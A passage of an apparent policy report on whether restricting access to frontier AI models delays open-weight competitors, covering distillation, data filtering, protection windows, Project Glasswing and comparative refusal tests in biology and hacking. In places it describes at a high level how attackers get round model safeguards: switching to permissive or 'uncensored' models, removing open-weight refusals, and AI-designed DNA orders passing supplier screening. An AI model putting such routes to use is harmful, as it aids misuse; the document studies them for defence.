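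American companies and officials want stronger protection, and Chinese developers want credit for their work, so each side has an interest in its own answer. A convincing test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, but nobody has published such a test for a frontier model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has himself argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, distillation raises test scores more than research ability.

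The teacher can also be an open-weight model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training its own open-weight model, Inkling. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this to become more common because the best open-weight models are now strong and may be easier to distil from. This helps developers who are behind the best open-weight model, but the developer of that model still needs a better teacher or some other way to improve.

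### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the model itself, with no lag. The September accusations concern outputs, and there is no public evidence that any leading open-weight model began as a stolen copy, but the threat is plausible. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

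Restricting who can use the ability does little to prevent theft of the model's weights, because they sit on the developer's servers either way. It may even make theft more attractive by removing the legal way to get the same help. Only good security at the company can prevent theft, and the company needs that whether or not it restricts access.

### Which way a gate moves the lag

A gate could lengthen the lag by withholding a model's answers. Kimi K3 may be an example, since it did much better on general benchmarks than on the governments' Chrome hacking test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it did worse on hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured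 abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

This is only a hypothesis. Kimi K3 may instead have had too little practice at finding security flaws, as Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggests. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find such flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Among the models Z.ai tried on the Chrome test, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3.

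Practice works well for hacking because a computer can check at once whether an attack succeeded. Much research has no such quick check. Good examples from a stronger model could therefore be harder to replace in research than in hacking, though nobody has tested this. If so, restricting research ability would delay followers more than restricting hacking ability would.

Hacking also provides the closest thing to a test of premise 3. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public from April 2026, and Fable 5's classifiers have blocked risky hacking requests since June. If followers depended on copying those answers, their lag in hacking should have grown, but AISI's estimate of it broadly held from July to December. This is the best evidence for premise 3, but those restrictions covered only certain fields. Anthropic still sold models that were excellent at programming, which is a large part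 of hacking, so distillers could still copy the underlying skill. If a developer withheld a whole model because of its research ability, distillers would have only weaker models to copy.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts "a temporary setback for some labs" if access to future models of this class stays restricted. It expects independent companies to suffer most, and large technology firms such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data, to suffer less. The author concludes that restricting access changes little. But independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai made the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so open-weight models could fall further behind closed ones even if Chinese AI as a whole barely slowed.

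A gate could also shorten the lag by sending users and money to open-weight developers. The main case is the June shutdown, when the government's order covered only foreign nationals but Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply, according to the company's statement in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Niels Provos, who used to lead security teams at Google and Stripe, said the order encouraged companies around the world to use cheap and very capable Chinese models.

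Some users did switch. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week Fable 5 came out to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose to 6.7%. The post puts GLM's earlier share at zero, although its own daily figures imply between 1% and 2%. Anthropic's total traffic on OpenRouter fell by only about 5%.

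The shutdown probably didn't cause all of this, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same week at a tenth of Fable 5's price and would have won customers anyway. Not all the money reaches Z.ai either, since any hosting company can download the weights and sell access to them. Permanently restricting access to the best research models would divert more customers than the 18-day shutdown did, but it is unclear how much faster open-weight developers would then progress.

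On balance, a gate on general research ability would probably lengthen the lag somewhat. Followers would immediately lose the best model to learn from, while any extra revenue they gained would take time to turn into chips and better models. Nothing here suggests that the effect would last for years, but even three extra months would be a large addition to a lag of four to eight months.

### The decision to publish

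Falling costs, copying and distillation can let a company build an equivalent of a closed model, but they don't explain why it would give the weights away. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of openness, concedes that open alternatives "aren't inevitable". Frontier models are expensive, and perhaps only firms with other profitable businesses can afford to share them, and only for a time. Meta was once the leading advocate of open models, but by August 2025 it had delayed the release of its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models closed, citing new safety concerns.

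A single publisher is enough to make an ability available to everyone, so one company's decision to stop publishing matters only if nobody else is close behind. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing before December 2026, the best open-weight model by Raschka's count would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been six months instead of three. The longer lag would have mattered, but it would have required several competing companies to stop at once.

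Z.ai has shown that such a company will at least delay releasing its weights. In August 2026, it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of testing. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But two weeks adds little to the lag.

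The guidelines that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI go further on paper. Tse and colleagues sort planned releases into three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone, should restrict or stage releases in the yellow zone, and should suspend releases in the red zone. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the guidelines treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers watch for small increases in risk that add up over successive releases. The dangers that define the red zone include hacking, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. General research ability is not among them, so a model could be outstanding at research and still qualify for the green zone.

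### Proposals to limit open releases

If publication is a choice, governments and companies can try to influence it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier models, similar to the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 465*, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and testing could become a legal requirement once the tests had proved reliable. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes his company's proposals as similar in spirit but "somewhat toothier".

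Testing alone would add a month to the lag at most, and less if a developer tested while finishing other work. Its value depends on how the developer responds to a bad result. A closed developer can add better classifiers, while an open-weight developer may have to retrain the model or withhold it. An American body would also have little power over Moonshot or Z.ai, though Hassabis hopes it would be a starting point for international standards.

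A developer can also release a model in stages. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a sequence that starts with monitored access for a few users, widens to the public and may end with the release of the weights. In between, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's computers without holding a copy. This gives customers much of what people want from open models, and the company can still revoke access. Giving the weights to approved users is riskier. Meta tried that with its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

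Another idea is to keep open-weight models an agreed distance behind the frontier. AI Frontiers describes this as an unspoken consensus that was forming among American companies in 2025. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and released GPT-5 two days later. A formal rule requiring a six-month gap would change little, since open-weight models are already about that far behind. It also wouldn't limit how dangerous open-weight models could become, because if closed models keep improving, open-weight ones could reach the same level six months later.

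Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It found that Inkling, even when fine-tuned not to refuse requests, was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. However, the company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient".

Legal duties could bind developers who would not act voluntarily. The EU's code of practice asks companies that publish the most capable models to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards and report serious incidents. Members of the US Congress have proposed allowing only low-risk frontier models to be published, with criminal penalties for uploading or downloading others. By August 2026 the Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for open models. China's national committee on cybersecurity standards has made a much milder call for open-source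 developers to state prohibited uses and warn users of risks. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The limit on open-weight models everywhere is therefore whatever the most permissive country with a capable developer allows.

### The case for openness at the frontier

AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. A restriction needs evidence that the risk is unacceptable, that it outweighs the benefits and that less burdensome measures cannot reduce it. The evidence should also be strong enough to give confidence in the estimate of risk. Safeguards in the model are only one defence. Suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials, banks can block payments and software companies can fix flaws, and all of these work whichever model an attacker uses.

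The essay counts dependence as a harm in its own right. If AI becomes essential to the economy and only closed models are good enough, every hospital, school and small business will have to rent its most important tool from a few companies and accept whatever changes they make. Anyone who has a model's weights can check it for hidden faults and adapt it themselves. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

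Z.ai makes a similar argument about security, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". One example is a 2026 breach, involving OpenAI's models, at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai also reports that its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Thinking Machines adds that safety researchers needed open weights to learn how easily a model's refusals can be removed.

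One of the essay's premises in 2025 was that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Eight months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, which makes the premise hard to defend for cybersecurity. It is easier to defend for laboratory biology, since the largest trial with beginners found no clear benefit from the models of 2025. The essay's argument about dependence doesn't rely on this premise, and it applies especially to research ability, which scientists everywhere would want.

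AI Frontiers accepts that governments might require outside testing before release, which is close to what Hassabis proposes. The two sides disagree about what to do when the tests are worrying but inconclusive. Advocates of openness would publish until someone shows that the danger is real, while their opponents would wait until someone rules it out. Nobody can take back published weights, so a needless wait of a few weeks is a less serious mistake than publishing a dangerous model. Waiting becomes a serious mistake if the tests never give a clear answer and the delay lasts for years.

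### Leaving hazardous texts out of training

Data filtering seems like it could resolve this dispute. If a model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, its developer can publish the weights without releasing that knowledge. Thinking Machines hopes this will work for much of biology, because the relevant knowledge often consists of specific findings, such as which reagent to use under which conditions. A model learns these from particular documents and could not easily deduce them.

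O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents about biology that could help with weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, far more than earlier safeguards withstood. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

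Other results are less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined it with BioRiskEval, a set of tests they present in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. In some cases fine-tuning quickly restored what the filter had removed. Even without fine-tuning, the model had some useful information about viruses, perhaps because it had learned general patterns from the genomes that remained. Filtering also failed when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on details of the method, which developers often don't publish.

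The first difficulty in filtering general research ability out of training data is deciding what to remove, because no separate body of text teaches it. A model can learn to notice a missing control, or a result that is probably noise, from papers in every science, statistics textbooks, and programmers' attempts to work out why their code fails. Removing all of this text would leave a model of little use to anyone, while removing only some would leave the same lessons in the rest. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones. Their example is attacking and defending computers, which are easier to separate than good and bad uses of experimental skill.

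A developer could filter out the facts about pathogens and still publish a model that was an excellent researcher, but filtering offers less protection the better the model is at research. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, and an attacker can let a model search the scientific literature. Thinking Machines admits that a capable model might also rediscover what the filter had removed.

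## What a lead of a few months can protect

Research ability will probably reach open-weight models whatever closed developers do, so a gate can delay its spread but not stop it. Premise 4 of the objection is that the months gained are worth little. But the delay could postpone harm from attacks, or prevent it if defenders use the time to make those attacks fail.

### The protection window

The protection window is the period in which a capability exists only behind developers' safeguards, which gives defenders time to prepare for its spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was replying to people who wanted to keep dangerous models out of public hands indefinitely. She agreed with them that such models could help terrorists carry out massive attacks, but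 she thought a permanent restriction would fail.

Toner's reason was that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep track of the frontier because few companies can afford to train the best model. But the skill needed to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, and training a model that reaches it gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

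Toner therefore proposed using the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Developers can extend this buffer by delaying when the capability becomes widely available, as a gate does, and researchers can extend it by predicting the capability earlier. In early 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

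*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders might do with a lead of a few months. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails. It can train employees to recognise the emails and let very few people open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also store false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage.

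Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time for this work. They also warn that people may not use the time. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

AI companies now make the same case. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others called for decisive use of "the defenders' window" in an open letter in August 2026.

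### Harm postponed

Even if defenders do nothing, a gate can reduce harm by keeping attackers on older models. Suppose the hazard, meaning the rate at which attacks cause expected harm (such as deaths per year), doubles every T months as the best model available to the public improves. If a gate leaves the public with open-weight models that are L months behind the frontier model, the hazard from people who depend on those models is 2^(−L/T) times what it would have been if the public had the frontier model.

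Some attackers will get past the gate or manage without the model. Let f be the share of misuse that the gate stops until an open equivalent arrives. At any moment, the gate then lowers total hazard by

f(1 − 2^(−L/T))

Nobody has measured T or f, so this example uses invented values. Suppose hazard doubles every 12 months (T) and the gate stops 60% of misuse (f). With a lag of four months, 2^(−4/12) is about 0.79, so hazard from the people the gate affects falls by 21%. Multiplying by 0.6 gives a total reduction of about 12%. With a lag of eight months, the total reduction is about 22%. If there would be 100 deaths a year without the gate, there would be about 88 with a four-month lag and about 78 with an eight-month lag.

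The reduction is larger when hazard grows faster:

| Time for hazard to double | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 36% |
| 12 months | 12% | 22% |
| 24 months | 7% | 12% |

The 60% figure for f may be too high. Without a gate, the developer's classifiers and monitoring would still cover public use and stop some attackers. If the gate stops only another 20% of misuse, the reduction falls from 12% to 4%.

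These percentages also assume that the developer gates every new model. A gate on a single model stops helping when an equally able open-weight model comes out. Even if the developer gates every model permanently, the benefit lasts only while capability and hazard keep rising. In the 12% case, deaths reach 100 a year a little over two months later than without the gate, and then keep climbing.

Now suppose the hazard rises from almost nothing to 100 deaths a year and levels off, perhaps because laboratory skill has become the main obstacle and better models no longer help. With the gate, the part of the hazard that it affects follows the same path four months later. Once that part has also levelled off, the gate prevents no more deaths. In total it has prevented 0.6 × 4/12 × 100 = 20 deaths, and keeping it in place longer doesn't change that number. With an eight-month lag, the total is 40.

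Postponing harm is therefore a weak reason, on its own, for a long-lasting gate. It has some value, since people who would have died this year get to live longer. But the gate burdens researchers every year and may provide that benefit only once.

### Harm prevented

A lead protects people more if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose a defence takes D months to build, defenders start when the closed model first exists, and the protection window lasts W months. If D is at most W, the defence is ready by the time attackers have the capability. If D is longer, people are exposed for D − W months, rather than the full D months without a gate.

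A lead of a few months helps even if defenders cannot finish building a defence before it ends. If the defence takes 18 months to build, a six-month lead cuts the period of exposure from 18 months to 12.

But this calculation assumes that the gate doesn't slow defenders down. That is doubtful for a model used mainly for research, because many of the scientists who would build the defences might lose access to it. Suppose they would need 12 months if everyone could use the model, leaving people exposed for all 12. If the gate provides a six-month window but slows the scientists to 16 months, exposure falls to ten months. If it slows them to 20 months, exposure rises to 14. A gate shortens exposure only if it delays defenders by less than the length of the window, so vetting them quickly may matter as much as having a long window.

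### Project Glasswing

The best-documented use of a protection window is in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the first results. By May 22, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

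Companies like these can repair their own software. Open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairing a flaw then took up to four steps:

1. An outside security firm reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic skipped this step for most of the flaws it reported.
2. Anthropic or the firm reports it to the project's maintainers.
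3. The maintainers write and release a patch.
4. Users install the patch.

Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. By convention, whoever found the flaw then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. A flaw reported on the first day could be patched on most computers within about two months. Open-weight models took five to seven months to reach roughly the level of Mythos Preview, which was enough time to deal with any one flaw.

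There was not enough time for all of them. The November figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard tracking its reports, and the May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on the security site Openwall (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
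| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers released about 100 patches a month and received about 650 reports. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

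The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first, since by May they had patched 14% of those rated high or critical severity. But Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed.

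The harshest public assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. The company counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in between. The maintainers of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six others as minor.

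Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly right and partly based on a misreading. The public ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs in its own products, which may be the part of the project that went best.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited only two. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed most of the flaws in time. VulnCheck's count of 1,654 duplicate findings is similarly ambiguous. If other people had already found and fixed those flaws, users were safer, but an attacker could also have found them without Mythos Preview.

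Anthropic's own report supports a better argument for the objector. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That work didn't require restricting access to the model. It went faster than the open-source repairs, largely because the companies could make the fixes themselves and did not have to wait for volunteers.

To help the volunteers, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and later set aside $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But credits help only with work that Claude can do. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the bottleneck in October, when Anthropic reorganised defenders' access into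 three tiers.

Glasswing refutes premise 4 as a general claim. Defenders found and repaired hundreds of flaws in widely used software before comparable open-weight models appeared. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked completely genuine. It is unknown how many attacks the project prevented, and most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch in November. Having more maintainers might have helped more than a longer lead.

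### The weaknesses in cryptography

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a different case, because the companies are protecting a discovery as well as a model. They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They told the US government about the weaknesses, and on December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) issued an advisory urging operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster.

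Cryptographers designed these newer methods to withstand quantum computers. The methods use different mathematics from the older ones, so the new weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Defenders therefore already had a remedy, and all that remained was the enormous job of installing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The warning cut years from their schedule, which suggests that people can build a defence much faster than usual when they have to.

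Open-weight models seem to trail closed models by roughly six to twelve months, counting from when the closed model first exists. The end of June 2027 is almost seven months after the companies' statement, and they made the discoveries some time before that. They may finish before an open-weight model can find the same weaknesses, but it could be close. Many hospitals, banks and local governments will probably take longer. The estimate is also rough because we can't predict from a lag in general capability when a model will make one particular discovery.

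Some of the damage can't be undone. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Changing the sender's encryption in 2027 won't protect a message that someone recorded in November 2026. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

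Warning defenders can also shorten the lead. Defenders need to know which systems to replace, but attackers can use the same information to work out where to look. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. British officials, who confirmed the discovery, said there was no immediate threat.

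An earlier discovery shows that defence is easier when it starts early. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. Mythos Preview had helped find the attack before any live system was at risk, so nobody had to replace anything. The case also shows that newer methods can fail. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) therefore argues that readiness is best measured by agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly.

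### Defence times in biology

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* asks what would happen if a model made a similar leap in biology. It says Anthropic gave defenders time by releasing Mythos Preview to them early, but calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice. The government's later response to Fable 5 was even more improvised, with the Commerce Department reportedly giving Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals.

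In biology, it is hard to know when the window has opened. A model that can break into computers does so directly, and testers can watch it happen. A biological attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, so SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually as models help people more. There may be no single day when a developer can announce that a dangerous capability has arrived, and governments may not treat the matter as urgent until much of the window has passed.

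The defences are also slower to build. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment.

Screening is probably the quickest of these to improve, since suppliers already have software that checks orders for dangerous sequences. But an attacker needs only one supplier with poor checks, so governments have to make the rules apply widely. President Biden's executive order on AI called for screening rules in October 2023, but in 2026 Liu and colleagues found that AI models could still design orders that got past suppliers' checks. Given that record, four to eight months is a short time to improve screening.

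Disease monitoring needs laboratories, trained staff and steady funding. A country with a good system might expand it within a year, while one starting from nothing would probably need several years. Early detection gives doctors and governments more time to respond to an attack, though it doesn't stop one.

Vaccines take longer still. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists working at record speed took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, in January 2020, to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. They also drew on years of earlier research into related viruses, and most of the world's population waited much longer for a dose. Defenders couldn't start developing a vaccine during a protection window, because they wouldn't know which pathogen an attacker would use. They could use the time to prepare factories or buy masks, which work against many diseases.

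A delay of a few months could shorten the period of vulnerability to a biological attack, but would rarely end it. An early forecast could give defenders more time than restricting access to research ability. By Toner's reckoning, defenders had warning about known pathogens from early 2025, well over a year before SecureBio called governments underprepared, so lack of time was not the only obstacle.

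SecureBio's proposals are mostly about recognising the danger. It wants independent evaluators to have proper access to frontier models, with legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. It also wants standard tests, so that results can be compared across models and over time, and it wants developers to withhold advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. These measures would help governments see when they have time to build defences and extend that time, but someone else would still have to build them.

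In a separate study, SecureBio tested whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead, so it concludes that their safeguards offer "little practical security" if equally capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is consistent with restricting research ability, but only if people use the four months.

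Defenders will also need suitable tools. Because Fable 5 was unusable for professional biology, vaccine researchers without access to Mythos were working without Anthropic's best model. Such restrictions on access can make defences take longer to develop.

### Preparing for dangers that nobody has listed

Glasswing gave defenders a list of flaws to repair. A developer that restricts access to a model because of its general research ability has no such list, because the worry is partly about attacks nobody has thought of.

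One answer is to use the model to make the list. Vetted researchers could ask it to look for weaknesses in medicine, industry or public infrastructure before attackers can. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography this way. A model that can choose questions and design experiments should be well suited to the task. But testers will search only the fields that occur to them, and an attacker may need only one they missed. People can also find problems much faster than they can fix them, as the backlog of software flaws shows.

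Defenders can also prepare without a list of specific weaknesses. In cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends safer default settings, more than one proof of identity at login, and thorough activity logs. These measures limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, as does reducing a program's attack surface, which means removing or closing off code that an attacker could reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude suggested 493 such changes across 25 open-source projects, and that the security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". Protective equipment plays a similar role in biology, as does backup power in a hospital whose electricity supply is attacked.

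The objector can reasonably reply that general defences are worth building with or without a gate, that most of them don't require the restricted model, and that many take years. A government that needs five years to prepare for an unknown pathogen should start now, and a six-month window covers only a tenth of that time. Meanwhile, the gate keeps a research tool from many of the scientists who could help build these defences. Toner herself concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once. A model with general research ability seems particularly likely to cause this, since it could help with many kinds of attack.

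A supporter of gates can answer that the size of the possible harm matters more than the share of the work completed. If an attack would kill a million people and has a 1% chance of happening in each year that the defences remain unfinished, finishing them six months sooner prevents 5,000 expected deaths. Gating every new model could also give defenders a permanent head start, because they would always have better tools than the public. Toner thinks that using the newest models to defend against older ones can work to some extent, in some cases. It probably works best against hacking, where a model can write the repair itself, and less well where somebody has to build a factory.

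The same arithmetic applies to the harm the gate does. If it delays a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year by six months, 5,000 more people die, which exactly cancels the benefit. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the dispute depends on the real ones. The gate does better if vetting lets medical researchers keep working and if defenders have a specific job they can finish in months, as they did with Glasswing. A developer that gates a model for its research ability without knowing who will use the time, or for what, can count only on postponement, which reduced the hazard by 12% to 22% in the example above.

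## What restrictions still prevent after an open equivalent exists

The delay a gate creates ends when somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. According to premise 5, the gate then stops almost nobody who intends harm, because anyone it turns away can use the open-weight model instead. But people who could switch don't always do so. The gate still prevents harm if some give up, or if they switch and do worse than they would have with the closed model.

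### What open-weight models refuse

Switching would be pointless if open-weight models refused the same requests as closed ones. To compare them, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 biology prompts to 52 models from ten developers. Experts with PhDs wrote the prompts for SecureBio and sorted them into three tiers:

- 249 prompts cover the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for practically everyone.
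- 149 prompts cover research that people could misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- 144 prompts cover harmless biology, including some questions that come close to dangerous subjects. Models should answer these for everyone.

Each model received each prompt ten times. The table shows how often six of the models refused the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers.

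| Model | Type | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July 2026) | Closed | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | Closed | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model in the study, and gpt-oss-120b was the most cautious open-weight one. An attacker wouldn't have to try many models to get an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts at least four times in ten, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues point out that trying different models takes no technical skill, only knowledge of which models exist.

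An answer may still be useless to an attacker, who needs a capable model that answers dangerous prompts. BioTIER counts any substantive reply, right or wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model. GLM-5.2 comes closer to what an attacker needs. It was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, and it answered about two-thirds of the dangerous prompts.

Attackers can also switch to a less strict closed model. In July, four leading closed models together answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts, although Claude Opus 4.8 answered none of them.

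When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

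The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

These results probably differ because the groups ran different tests. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse openly dangerous questions and requests that state bad intentions much more often than tasks that look like ordinary technical work. All three groups tested the model with its refusals in place. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can disable them, so the tests show the least help an attacker could expect.

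### Obstacles to switching

Finding a permissive model is easy. Alger (2026) reports that researchers found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. One person can download many models, and a weak model can carry the same label as a strong one, so these figures don't show how many people have a capable permissive model.

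Hardware need not be an obstacle either, because hosting companies sell cheap access to models too large for a home computer. The molecular biology comparison by bede.im used such access, and its nine runs on six models cost $4.59 in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro's two complete literature reviews cost four and five cents.

Hosting restores some of the control a developer loses by publishing weights. The hosting company takes payment, can see the requests and may add its own safeguards. CAISI, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, warned that its findings on safeguards might not hold for hosted versions of the model.

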